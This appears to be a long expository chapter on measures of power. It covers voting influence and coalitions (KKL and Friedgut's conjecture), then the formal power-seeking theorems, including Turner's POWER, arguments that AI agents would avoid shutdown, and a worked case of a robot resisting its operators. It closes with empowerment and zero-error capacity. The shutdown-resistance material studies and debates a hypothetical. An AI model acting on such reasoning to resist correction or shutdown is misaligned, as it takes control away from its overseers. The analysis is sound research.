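In 1988, Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved a theorem, known as KKL, about yes-or-no voting rules that are *balanced*, meaning that yes and no are equally likely when everyone votes at random. Under every such rule with n voters, at least one voter has influence of order log n/n or more. It follows that some coalition of order n/log n voters can make the result yes with probability 1 − ε, for any fixed ε above zero, and some coalition of the same order can make it no. As n grows, these coalitions fall below any fixed fraction of the voters, such as 5%.

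A greedy argument leads from one influential voter to a coalition. It is easiest to follow for a *monotone* rule, in which changing a vote from no to yes never changes the result from yes to no.

1. Find the voter with the most influence, I, and fix that vote at yes. With probability I the other votes leave this voter pivotal. In those cases the result used to be yes half the time and is now always yes. In all other cases nothing changes. The chance of yes therefore rises by I/2.
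2. Treat what remains as a rule for n − 1 voters and look for the most influential of them. The rule is no longer balanced, but KKL has a version for this case. If the chance of yes is p, some voter has influence of order p(1 − p) log n/n or more.
3. Repeat. Each step removes at least a fraction of order log n/n of the remaining chance of no, so about n/log n steps cut that chance in half. Reaching ε takes about log(1/ε) halvings.

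The logarithm makes the theorem useful. It is easy to show that some voter under a balanced rule has influence of at least 1/n, but if each step gained only that much, the coalition might have to include nearly everyone. With the logarithm, the coalition's share of the electorate shrinks slowly as the number of voters grows.

KKL shows only that some coalition of this size exists, and a different group of the same size might have no influence. The coalition also can't guarantee the result, because the probability 1 − ε assumes that everyone else votes at random. Under majority rule, a minority coalition would lose if all the other voters united against it.

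### Influence in one direction

When voters have only two options, fixing one vote at yes raises the chance of a yes outcome by half that vote's influence, and fixing it at no lowers the chance by the same amount. This symmetry disappears when voters have more than two options.

For votes with many options, a voter's influence is the probability that, given the others' votes, that voter can bring about either result. At the warehouse gate, if both robots choose their commands at random, robot b has influence 1/3 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, while robot a has influence 1 in both.

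In another voting rule, each of n voters picks a number from 0 to n − 1, and a proposal passes only if nobody picks 0. With 100 voters picking at random, it passes with probability 0.99^100, or about 0.37. A voter can decide the result whenever none of the other 99 picks 0, which also has a probability of about 0.37. This is more than four times a voter's influence in a majority vote of about the same size.

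Any voter can make the proposal fail by picking 0. A coalition that leaves out any voter cannot force it to pass, because its members can only avoid picking 0 themselves, and someone outside the coalition could still pick it.

| Size of coalition | Chance of passing if it wants yes | Chance of failing if it wants no |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 1 |
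| 90 | 0.90 | 1 |

*A Resolution of Friedgut's Conjecture on Influential Coalitions* (Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani, 2026) makes the difference precise by defining influence *towards* a result as the increase in that result's chance when one voter can choose their vote after seeing everyone else's. Under the nobody-picks-0 rule with 100 voters, each voter has influence 0.366 towards failure and 0.004 towards passing. The ordinary measure of influence adds the two, so it does not show which result a voter can force.

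### Friedgut's conjecture

This asymmetry once misled some of the leading researchers in the field. In 1992 Jean Bourgain, Kahn, Kalai, Yitzhak Katznelson and Linial proved that, however many options the voters have, some voter under a balanced rule has influence of order log n/n or more. They also claimed that applying this result repeatedly gives a small coalition that can force either outcome. In *Small Influential Coalitions in $[0,1]^n$ via the Junta Theorem*, Friedgut (2026), Friedgut recalls getting stuck on that step as a first-year graduate student, the evening before he was to present their paper to a seminar. The step was wrong, and the 1992 paper contained a counterexample, a continuous version of the nobody-picks-0 rule.

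The example has a small coalition that can force failure. Friedgut therefore conjectured in a 2004 paper that every rule has a small coalition that can force at least one of the two results with high probability. Filmus, Hambardzumyan, Hatami and colleagues (2019), in *Biasing Boolean Functions and Collective Coin-Flipping Protocols over Arbitrary Product Distributions*, proved this for yes-or-no votes in which each voter may lean one way. Their coalitions were only slightly larger than those in KKL. One can encode a vote with many options as a string of yes-or-no votes, but then the size of the coalition depends on the number of options.

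Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani proved the full conjecture in September 2026, showing that a coalition of order n/√(log n) is enough, however many options the voters have. Their proof first builds a coalition that pushes the result towards no. As long as some voter has influence of at least c√(log n)/n towards no, where c is a small constant, that voter joins the coalition and votes for the option most favourable to no. Each step raises the chance of no by at least that amount, so the number of steps is at most of order n/√(log n). If the chance of no reaches 1 − ε, the coalition is complete.

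Otherwise, the process stops because no remaining voter has enough influence towards no. The difficult part of the proof is showing that some other coalition can then force yes. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani encode each vote as many yes-or-no votes that are rarely yes, then apply a theorem by Hamed Hatami about rules with low total influence. If the voters' influences towards no add up to τ, the theorem gives a coalition whose size is at most exponential in τ². Here τ is at most c√(log n), so the coalition has fewer than √n voters if c is small enough.

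Two voting rules illustrate the two cases. Under the nobody-picks-0 rule, the process ends after one step, with a single voter who forces failure. Under the reverse rule, a proposal passes if anybody picks 0. With 100 voters, each then has an influence of only 0.004 towards failure, and these influences add up to 0.37. A total this low means that a small coalition can force the opposite result. Here, a single voter can make the proposal pass by picking 0.

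Friedgut suspected that Hatami's theorem was stronger than the proof needed, and asked ChatGPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to read the paper and check whether Friedgut's own simpler *junta theorem* would be enough. The junta theorem shows that a rule with low total influence behaves almost like a rule that depends on only a few votes. The model returned a simpler proof within minutes. After one more suggestion, it produced the version that Friedgut published, which also has a better bound, of order n/(ε log n).

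The new proof gives each voter a small probability ρ of being an extremist, who always picks either the highest or the lowest option. At first all the extremists pick the lowest option, and then a growing share of them switch to the highest. If the rule is monotone, so that higher votes favour yes, the chance of yes rises as they switch, at a rate equal to the total influence of the voters. Since the chance can rise by at most 1, the total influence must be at most 1/ρ for some mix of extremists. For that mix, the junta theorem gives a small coalition that can force one of the results, for example yes.

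The last step is to return to the original vote, which has no extremists. If all the extremists pick the highest option, yes becomes at least as likely as before. The coalition can produce the same effect by recruiting about ρn voters at random and having them all pick that option. With ρ of order 1/(ε log n), the original coalition has fewer than √n voters, so recruits make up most of the enlarged coalition.

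Friedgut credits Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani with the breakthrough and says the two suggestions to the model were Friedgut's only mathematical contribution. An earlier attempt to prove the conjecture with a weaker version of ChatGPT had failed. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani also used ChatGPT Pro to explore ideas and prove several technical parts of their paper.

For a fixed ε, Friedgut's bound has the same order, n/log n, as KKL's bound for yes-or-no votes. Nobody knows whether coalitions need to be that large. In 1993 Miklós Ajtai and Linial showed that there are nearly balanced yes-or-no rules under which no coalition of up to order n/(log n)² voters can change the chance of either result by more than a small amount. The gap between the two bounds is a factor of log n, which is about 14 for a million voters. Bourgain, Kahn and Kalai (2024), in *Influential Coalitions for Boolean Functions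 I*, disproved two stronger conjectures that had grown out of KKL's theorem.

### Voting before or after the others

Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani let the coalition see all the other votes before it casts its own. This assumption comes from a problem Ben-Or and Linial studied, in which computers broadcast random messages to agree on a shared coin toss. An adversary that controls some of the computers can wait for the honest messages before sending its own. In Friedgut's proof, the coalition commits to its votes first. The first assumption corresponds to beta-effectivity and the second to alpha-effectivity, except that the other votes are random.

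Under a monotone rule, it makes no difference whether a coalition chooses its votes before or after seeing the other votes. If any combination of the coalition's votes would produce yes, then so would every member picking the highest option. A coalition that wants yes can therefore pick the highest option without seeing the other votes and succeed in exactly the same cases. If it wants no, it can do the same with the lowest option.

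The order can matter a lot under other rules. Suppose a proposal passes if the number of yes votes is odd. A voter who sees all the other votes can always produce either result, so every voter has influence 1. A coalition that votes first has no effect on the probability of passing if even one person outside it votes by tossing a fair coin, because that vote makes an odd or even total equally likely. Chattopadhyay and Gurumukhani's theorem still covers this rule, but only for a coalition that votes last.

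## Power-seeking theorems and the POWER measure

A voter's influence concerns a single decision, but much AI research needs a broader score of how well an agent could do from its current position across many possible goals. This score helps test the *instrumental convergence* thesis of Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom. They argued that agents with almost any final goal would try to stay in operation and gather resources, because both would help them achieve it. Critics, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, replied that this attributes human instincts to machines.

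Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, set psychology aside and determined which actions are best in a Markov decision process (MDP) for most of the reward functions an agent might have. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) answers the critics informally, arguing that because power is useful for pursuing objectives, the argument does not depend on AI systems sharing our evolutionary history.

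### The formula

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and write the formal measure in capitals. For an agent in state s,

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

- R is a reward function, which gives every state a number. The modeller chooses a probability distribution over reward functions, and E is the average over that distribution. In the simplest case, each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1.
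- γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward t steps from now counts γ to the power t times as much as a reward now.
- V*(s, γ) is the optimal value, the highest total of discounted rewards that any policy can expect from s. The agent can use a different policy for each R.
- R(s) is the reward for the current state. The formula subtracts it because the agent is already there and cannot affect it.
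- (1 − γ)/γ rescales the total. The discounts on all later steps add up to γ/(1 − γ), so this factor turns the total into an average reward per step.

An agent that has shut down for good has only one future, so its POWER is 1/2, the average of one random number. An agent that can move between two rooms and stay in either will choose the better one, so its POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. If the agent can stay in its starting room but must return at once from the second, its POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ). This is close to 2/3 for an agent that cares only about the next step. It falls towards 7/12, or about 0.58, as γ approaches 1, because a patient agent that prefers the second room can spend only half its time there.

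A state's POWER depends on the chosen distribution over reward functions. If every function in the distribution rewarded only being switched off, the shutdown state would have the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore looked for comparisons that hold under most distributions.

### Swapping the rewards

Suppose a robot in a hallway can shut itself down for good, or enter one of two rooms and stay there. It maximizes its long-run average reward, so it chooses the outcome with the highest reward. There are six ways to assign three different rewards, such as 10, 5 and 0, to the three outcomes.

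| Shutdown | Room 1 | Room 2 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | shut down |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | shut down |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | room 1 |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | room 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | room 2 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | room 2 |

Shutting down is best in two of the six rows. In either of those rows, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for room 1 makes room 1 best, and swapping it with the reward for room 2 makes room 2 best. Each row in which shutdown is best therefore produces two in which staying on is best, and all four resulting rows are different. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the same numbers for a choice in the video game Pac-Man between dying to a ghost, eating a cherry and eating an apple.

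The general theorem compares two actions, a and a′. It assumes that the futures available after a include a copy of those available after a′, meaning that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every future after a′ into a future after a. It also assumes that the agent can reach the states involved only by taking one of these two actions. Then whenever a reward function makes action a′ strictly better, swapping the rewards of the same pairs of states makes action a strictly better. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so among all the ways of rearranging a reward function's values across states, a′ cannot be strictly better in more cases than a is.

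Turner and colleagues define the *orbit* of a reward function as the set of all ways to rearrange its rewards among the states. In the theorem, a statement holds for "most reward functions" if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements satisfy it strictly as violate it strictly, so "most" can mean exactly half. This definition gives every rearrangement the same weight, including ones that no developer would write down, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be much more likely than others in practice.

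Exact copies are rare in messy environments. For agents that maximise their long-run average reward, it is enough to compare the places where they could end up. A shutdown state is one state that the agent can never leave. If there are at least two other states in which it could stay for ever, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere other than shutdown. Turner and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a robot in a room with a vase. Most reward functions favour not breaking the vase at once, because breaking it removes options. (Attainable utility preservation, a method for limiting side effects, also looks at what an agent could still achieve.)

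The best action can lead to a state with less POWER. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. With random rewards, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. This is possible because POWER is an average, so large gains for a minority of goals can raise it even when the other action is better for most goals.

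### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AI systems are seldom optimal, and later theorems relax the assumption of optimality. Turner and Tadepalli consider any procedure that turns a parameter setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. They call it *retargetable* from outcomes A to outcomes B if, for each setting that leads to A, n distinct rearrangements of it lead to B. At least n times as many settings then lead to B as to A. In the hallway, n is 2. The procedure need not maximise anything, and even a learner that tries actions at random and keeps the best one can be retargetable.

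Turner and Tadepalli's main illustration is Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which rewards are rare. An early learning algorithm called DQN never gets out of the first room, so changing the reward cannot retarget it to the rooms beyond. Go-Explore, which explores better, can learn to leave the room if the reward lies elsewhere. They infer that better training methods will tend to be more retargetable, and so produce stronger tendencies to seek power.

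Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, asked whether training would remove the tendency. An agent's behaviour in training does not show what rewards it would assign to states it never visited, so those rewards can be swapped and the goal will still fit the training data. They consider an agent in an unfamiliar state where it can choose to shut down and from which it cannot get back to any training state. If the agent values the future highly enough and there are n states to which it could keep returning, then for each compatible goal that favours shutdown, at least n others favour avoiding it. With n = 9, at least 90% of the compatible goals that favour one or the other favour avoiding shutdown. They also assume that the agent learns a goal, and that training picks this goal at random from the compatible ones.

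### Robot b's score

In a deterministic environment with only one agent, the optimal value is guaranteed, because the agent can choose the best path and nothing will interfere. In that case, POWER averages what the agent can force. When chance or other agents are involved, the optimal value is an expectation that depends on the probabilities of chance events and on how the other agents behave.

Suppose the two robots at the warehouse gate each act once and the gate then never changes. Robot b's rewards for an open gate and a closed gate are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Robot a again picks each of its three actions with probability one third. In scenario 1, b's average reward is 1/2 when a opens or closes the gate, and 2/3 when a delegates and b chooses the result with the higher reward. Its POWER is the average over a's three actions, 5/9. In scenario 2, b's command never matters,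 so its POWER is 1/2.

If a instead delegates with probability d, b's POWER in scenario 1 is 1/2 + d/6. b's influence is d, the probability that b's command decides the gate's position, so b's POWER here increases linearly with its influence, starting from 1/2 when it has none.

| How robot a behaves | b's average best value, scenario 1 | b's average best value, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| works against b | 1/3 | 1/3 |
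| picks each action with probability 1/3 | 5/9 | 1/2 |
| works for b | 2/3 | 2/3 |

If robot a is hostile, it gives b whichever result b likes less. The smaller of two random numbers averages 1/3, so that is b's average worst-case value. Robot a controls the gate, so it scores 2/3 in both scenarios whatever b does.

In *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (midco and TurnTrout, 2021), Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner extend POWER to several agents. In the comments, Turner recalls that he first thought of power as the ability to get one's way against everyone else's best efforts, but then decided this was not quite right. For a game played once, he now takes the agent's situation to be the other players' strategies, whereas in an MDP it is the agent's current state.

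In their definition, each player i has a *type* t, drawn at random, that determines what it wants. A *strategy profile* σ says how every player of every type will act. Then

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over actions x of f(t, x, σ₋ᵢ)],

where f is the reward that player i expects from action x if the others follow their parts of σ, written σ₋ᵢ. The average is over i's possible types.

A measure that holds the other agents' strategies fixed leaves out an agent's power to change those strategies. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver known to be willing to tear off the steering wheel can make the other swerve. Turner agrees that this is a kind of power but treats it as out of scope.

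### When one player's gain is another's loss

A game is *constant-sum* if the players' rewards add up to the same number c in every outcome. Stavrianos and Turner prove that the players' POWER in such a game adds up to at least c. The sum equals c exactly when σ is a *Nash equilibrium*, in which no player can do better by changing only its own strategy.

A player's POWER is the payoff it would get from its best reply to the others' strategies, which is at least its current payoff. The players' current payoffs add up to c, so their total POWER is at least c. It exceeds c if any player could do better by switching strategies.

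The excess arises because POWER, like beta-effectivity, treats each player as if they moved second. In matching pennies, Even wins if the coins match and Odd wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser 0. If both players choose heads, Even already wins and so has POWER 1. Odd could win by switching to tails, and so also has POWER 1. The total is 2, although only one of them can win. If both toss their coins fairly instead, each has POWER 1/2 and the total is 1.

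Daniel Kokotajlo, a commenter on the post, disliked the implication that players' total power rises as they all play worse, and suggested measuring each player's share of the total instead. Turner replied that the formal result reflects something real, because better play leaves fewer mistakes for others to exploit. The shares would not show this, because they always add up to 1.

With two players and no private information, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that a player's POWER at equilibrium equals its worst-case value, the most the player can guarantee. Away from equilibrium, POWER can be higher because the opponent may not be playing as well as it could.

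Stavrianos and Turner conjecture a wider principle of *power-scarcity*, under which one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. They have proved it only for constant-sum games, where the players' interests are completely opposed. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that several parties can lose control at once. The gate is a simpler exception, because if delegation stops working, b's POWER falls from 5/9 to 1/2 while a's stays at 2/3.

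### Luck that counts as power

Robot b has no influence in scenario 2 but still scores 1/2. Its score also depends on what a wants, even though b remains powerless. Under the multi-agent definition, b's POWER is 2/3, as high as a's, if a always wants the same result as b and so brings it about, but 1/3 if a always wants the opposite. In Brian Barry's terms, POWER measures success, which includes luck as well as decisiveness.

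Another commenter, Ericf, made the related complaint that power in sociology is roughly how much someone can change their surroundings, while POWER is a kind of result. Turner replied that many philosophers use "power" to mean the ability to do a wide range of things, and that POWER is the expected ability to get desirable results under many definitions of "desirable". This is a fair defence of the one-agent measure, but it doesn't resolve the case of the friendly robot a, which gives b good results without giving b any ability.

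A better defence applies to the one-agent case. If the rewards of different states are independent and have the same distribution, and the environment does not respond to the agent's goal, then an agent that ignores its goal gets the same average reward from every state, 1/2 in these examples. Luck therefore adds the same amount to every score and cannot affect which state has more POWER. It does distort comparisons when other agents' behaviour depends on this agent's goal.

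A person can also lose control without receiving less value. Oberman describes an adviser that has gained influence ε over a person but only ever sends harmless advice. The person still gets the full value of 1 per round but can guarantee only 1 − ε. No average based on how the adviser actually behaves reflects this loss.

Turner and colleagues discuss a different kind of luck, that of happening to choose the right action. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, so you have the power to win the lottery if power is measured by optimal value. In their model, an agent has an astronomical number of actions and can go left or right. On the left, half the actions lead to one final state and half to another. On the right, one action leads to a third final state, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth. Going right gives more POWER because three final states are available there and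 only two on the left, but an agent that learns by trial and error would almost certainly never find the two that each require a specific action.

The solution is to replace the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually use for each goal. With random rewards, the starting state's POWER is then 1/2 for an agent that knows nothing about the environment, 3/4 once it can find three of the five final states, and 5/6 once it can find all five. The measure no longer counts strategies the agent could never discover, but it still counts outcomes that depend on other people's goodwill.

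### Comparing options without a score

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats an agent's power as the set of lotteries (probability distributions over final outcomes) it can bring about by choosing a strategy, rather than as an average. Under a's one-third policy, working delegation adds to the lotteries that b can bring about and removes none, so b has more power in scenario 1 whatever b wants.

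Tarsney then asks which of two situations an agent would choose if we knew nothing about its goals except that it maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random, subject to three conditions: no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is almost certain to care about something. Situation X can give more power than situation Y in four ways.

| Ordering | Condition | How often the agent chooses X |
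|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y does, and more | more than half the time |
| Interiority | every lottery in Y lies strictly inside the set that X offers | always (probability 1) |
| Permuted inclusion | inclusion holds after relabelling the outcomes | at least half the time |
| Permuted interiority | interiority holds after relabelling the outcomes | more than half the time |

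Under inclusion, whether the agent gains depends on its goal. Robot b gains from working delegation only if it wants the gate open. If it wants the gate closed, its best chance of that is 2/3 in both scenarios. Under interiority, an agent can always move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so every agent that prefers some outcomes to others gains. A generally useful resource such as money might have this effect.

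Relabelling outcomes weakens the prediction. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with chances of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with chances of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with chances of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives more power under permuted inclusion, because its first lottery matches the one from going up with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, and its second is an extra option. But an agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, so each direction is equally likely.

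The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that some definitions of power make it a tautology that power is useful. Tarsney concedes that the first two results are elementary but thinks they have practical consequences. An agent that stands to gain from extra power may give something up or take a risk to get it. The results also cover several goals proposed as instrumentally convergent. For example, a destroyed agent is left with a single lottery. If a surviving agent could produce the same lottery by doing nothing, survival cannot reduce its options. Free information cannot reduce them either, since the agent can always ignore it.

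Many pairs of situations cannot be ranked. With ten possible outcomes, one situation might let you rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another might let you raise the chance of any one to 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12. Someone who would be happy with anything except one disaster should choose the first, which makes a good outcome certain instead of 11/12 likely. Someone who wants only one particular outcome should choose the second, where its chance is 1/4 instead of 1/9. Tarsney uses such pairs to prove that no complete ranking of situations can predict the choices of agents whose goals are unknown. POWER ranks every pair of states only because the modeller has chosen a distribution over rewards.

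The problem shrinks as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with probability 1. No other situation serves any goal better, so an agent may accept large sacrifices or risks to get there. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. Predictions of power-seeking are therefore stronger for an AI system with a real chance of dominating the world than for one among many rivals, where trying to gain power is risky and can rule out other things the system wants.

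Even absolute power need not reduce anyone else's power. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering a pizza are so deferential that they would accept any toppings one of them suggested. Each has absolute power, given how the others behave. In the terms used for the gate, each has great influence, but none can force any choice of toppings, because the others could refuse. Tarsney expects power to be at least partly rivalrous once people want different things and stop deferring, but leaves the formal question open.

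### How much power an agent would pursue

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it does not support fears of an existential catastrophe. Even if power helps with many goals, most agents may not pursue it, and those that do may stop short of permanently disempowering humanity. Thorstad calls the claim that many agents would permanently disempower humanity *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, and argues that the case for existential risk depends on it. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they care about other things too.

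Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are mostly about avoiding shutdown. They would matter if an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity and its operators wanted to switch it off, but they don't show that a system would try to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad also cites Gallow's argument that disempowering humans could reduce an agent's options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

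The second objection replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once the agent enters Dreamland, it can never leave. With enough of these states, the swapping argument implies that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland. If so, designers have an easy way to make an agent retire. If a clever agent would instead see that the states of Dreamland are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do.

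This objection exposes a real weakness. If we replace shutdown in the hallway example with ten standby states that differ only in their numbers, the robot has twelve places to end up, and standby is best in 10/12 of the reward assignments instead of 1/3, even though nothing of practical importance has changed. Tarsney's inclusion and interiority results don't have this problem, because they compare the lotteries directly and never exchange one outcome for another.

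Thorstad's third objection is that swapping the values an agent assigns to outcomes doesn't show how easily the agent could have had the swapped values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would be a robber if the two numbers were exchanged, but that doesn't mean this person could easily have become one. Thorstad argues that a capable AI system trained in reasonable if imperfect conditions likewise need not be lucky to have harmless goals, no matter how many rearrangements of those goals would be harmful.

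Krakovna and Kramar's theorem offers a partial answer, because it swaps only the rewards of states that training never reached. But it assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit. In their own example, an agent in the video game CoinRun always found the coin at the end of the level during training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It had learned a wrong goal that was closely related to its training, rather than a random one. Turner and Tadepalli argue that different rewards in training would probably produce different internal goals, which would make the whole training process retargetable. They call this speculation, and say that their results do not prove that anyone will build power-seeking AI.

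Tarsney replies that the argument does not need to show that nearly all agents would seek power, because even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would do so would be reason enough to worry. But Tarsney's random goals represent our ignorance, and 50% is a sensible estimate only if we have no better information about how developers will train the system.

### Wanting to stay on and being able to

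*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues separately that many goals give an agent reasons to seek power and that misaligned AI systems could gain control of key levers of power. The theorems concern the first claim. In the hallway example, shutdown is an action the robot can decline, and nobody else is there to press the button. Turner and colleagues conclude that long-run reward maximisers would generally stop people from deactivating them "if physically possible", which leaves open whether it is possible.

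Tarsney thinks the most interesting calculation would cover an agent that has only a limited chance of gaining power and is penalized if it fails. In a simple version, the hallway robot's operators try to switch it off, and it can comply or resist. The rewards for shutdown and the two rooms are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. If the robot resists successfully, it goes to whichever room has the higher reward. If it fails, the operators shut it down anyway, and it receives the shutdown reward minus 0.1.

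| Chance that resistance succeeds | Share of reward functions that favour resisting |
|---|---|
| 90% | 66% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 20% | 29% |
| 10% | 1% |

Without the penalty, the share is 67% however small the chance of success, because the robot loses nothing by trying. The original count of options therefore does not show whether resistance would work, or how many agents would still attempt it if failure carried a penalty.

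The theorems give good reason to expect an agent with long-term goals to tend to keep its options open when it gives up little by doing so, which can include staying switched on. Predicting that it would overcome human resistance requires a further premise about what it could achieve against people trying to stop it. POWER does not supply that premise, because it treats other people's behaviour as fixed. The relevant measure is the worst-case value, which Turner considered first and then set aside.

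## Empowerment, and two ways an assistant can misjudge human power

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed *empowerment*, a measure of power that, unlike POWER, needs no rewards or goals. It treats an agent's actions as the input to a communication channel and the later state of the world as the output. An agent has high empowerment if an observer could learn a lot about the later state from the agent's choice of action.

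*Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with the example of a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it prepares them for situations that may come up. Empowerment measures this preparedness. It is an attractive objective for AI assistants because an assistant that doesn't know what a person wants could still try to raise that person's empowerment.

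### Choices and results in bits

The calculation starts from *entropy*, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. If an agent is equally likely to enter any of four rooms, an observer's uncertainty about the room is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The *mutual information* between an action A and a later state S is the amount by which learning the action reduces the uncertainty about the state:

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A).

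If all four doors work, knowing the action settles which room the agent is in. The remaining uncertainty is 0, so the mutual information is 2 bits. If the agent always enters the first room, the mutual information is 0, because there was no uncertainty to begin with. The other doors still work, however, and a measure of ability should count them. Empowerment therefore uses whichever action probabilities make the mutual information largest:

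Empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all probability distributions on the agent's actions.

Information theorists call this maximum the *capacity* of the channel. It describes what the agent could do, even if the agent never behaves in the way that achieves it.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results the agent can bring about, and the agent can force each of them. Klyubin and colleagues' first example was a maze of 100 cells, in which an agent can step in four directions or stay put. They treated five moves in a row as one action and found that empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, so the agent can reach 11 cells from the most cramped position and 46 from the best one.

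Empowerment depends on the horizon, which is the number of steps the agent can take. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a tiny locked room can score as highly as one in an open field. With a horizon of 100 steps, the agent in the maze can reach any cell from any other, so its empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere and doesn't distinguish better positions from worse ones.

### Influence without a guarantee

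When results are uncertain, empowerment can be positive even if the agent can't force any outcome. Suppose one button leaves a door open with probability 0.6 and another leaves it open with probability 0.4. If the agent presses each button half the time, the uncertainty about the door is 1 bit. Learning which button the agent pressed reduces that uncertainty to 0.97 bits. The agent's empowerment is therefore about 0.03 bits, even though neither button guarantees that the door ends up open or closed.

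Claude Shannon proved that a sender can send messages at any rate below a channel's capacity and make the chance of error as small as desired by spreading each message over many uses of the channel. At 0.03 bits per use, a single yes-or-no message takes at least 34 uses on average. A cruder method is to press the same button 101 times and have the receiver go by the majority of results, which gives the right message about 98% of the time.

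Repetition makes the message reliable, but each press still leaves the door as the agent wants only 60% of the time. If the door matters only once, say during a fire, the channel's capacity doesn't help the agent.

The strict counterpart is *zero-error capacity*, which *Zero-error communication via quantum channels* (2010) describes as the largest number of bits per use that a sender can transmit with certainty, in the limit of many uses. Two actions are *confusable* if some result is possible after both of them. Only actions that are not confusable can carry a message without risk of error. Zero-error capacity therefore depends only on which results are possible after each action, not on how likely they are. Two buttons that work 99.9% of the time have a zero-error capacity of zero, the same as two that work 60% of the time.

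Zero-error capacity is closely related to control. If two actions are not confusable, let X be the set of results that are possible after the first. The first action forces X and the second prevents it, so the agent controls X. Conversely, an agent that controls some set has one action that forces it and another that prevents it, and no result is possible after both. An agent therefore controls at least one outcome set exactly when its zero-error capacity is above zero. (The channel must give a positive probability to everything that the others might do.)

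Engineers meet the same distinction when they steer an unstable system over an unreliable link. Suppose any deviation from the desired position doubles at each step. According to *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization*, stabilizing such a system is impossible in any reasonable sense if the link's ordinary capacity is below 1 bit per step. But enough ordinary capacity doesn't guarantee that the deviation stays within fixed limits. *Bounded State Estimation over Finite-State Channels* (2020) explains that keeping the errors in an estimate of the system's position within a fixed bound forever, with probability 1, depends on zero-error capacity. Common models of noisy links have a zero-error capacity of zero, so the worst errors over these links grow without limit.

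The same thing can happen with the controls. *Control Capacity* (2017) studies systems whose controls have a randomly varying effect, and defines an ordinary and a zero-error capacity for them. The zero-error capacity is zero if the random effect can be arbitrarily large. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* concludes that ordinary capacity is too optimistic for control and zero-error capacity too pessimistic. It places a third quantity, "anytime capacity", between them, which applies when large deviations are acceptable as long as they are rare.

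### Robot b's empowerment

In scenario 1 of the gate example from Chen and colleagues, under robot a's one-third policy, the chance of an open gate is 1/3 or 2/3, depending on robot b's command, so b's empowerment is 0.08 bits. If a always delegates, b decides the result every time and has 1 bit of empowerment. In scenario 2, b's empowerment is always 0.

The table is for scenario 1. It assumes that a opens and closes the gate equally often when it does not delegate, and that b's sensors record only the gate's position. If the sensors also record what a did, b's empowerment under the one-third policy rises to 0.33 bits, because the record shows when b's command took effect. The gate's position reveals the whole command in those cases and nothing about it in the others.

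| How often a delegates | b's influence | b's empowerment, sensing only the gate | b's empowerment, also sensing a's action | b's zero-error capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one third of the time | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 90% of the time | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0 |
| always | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

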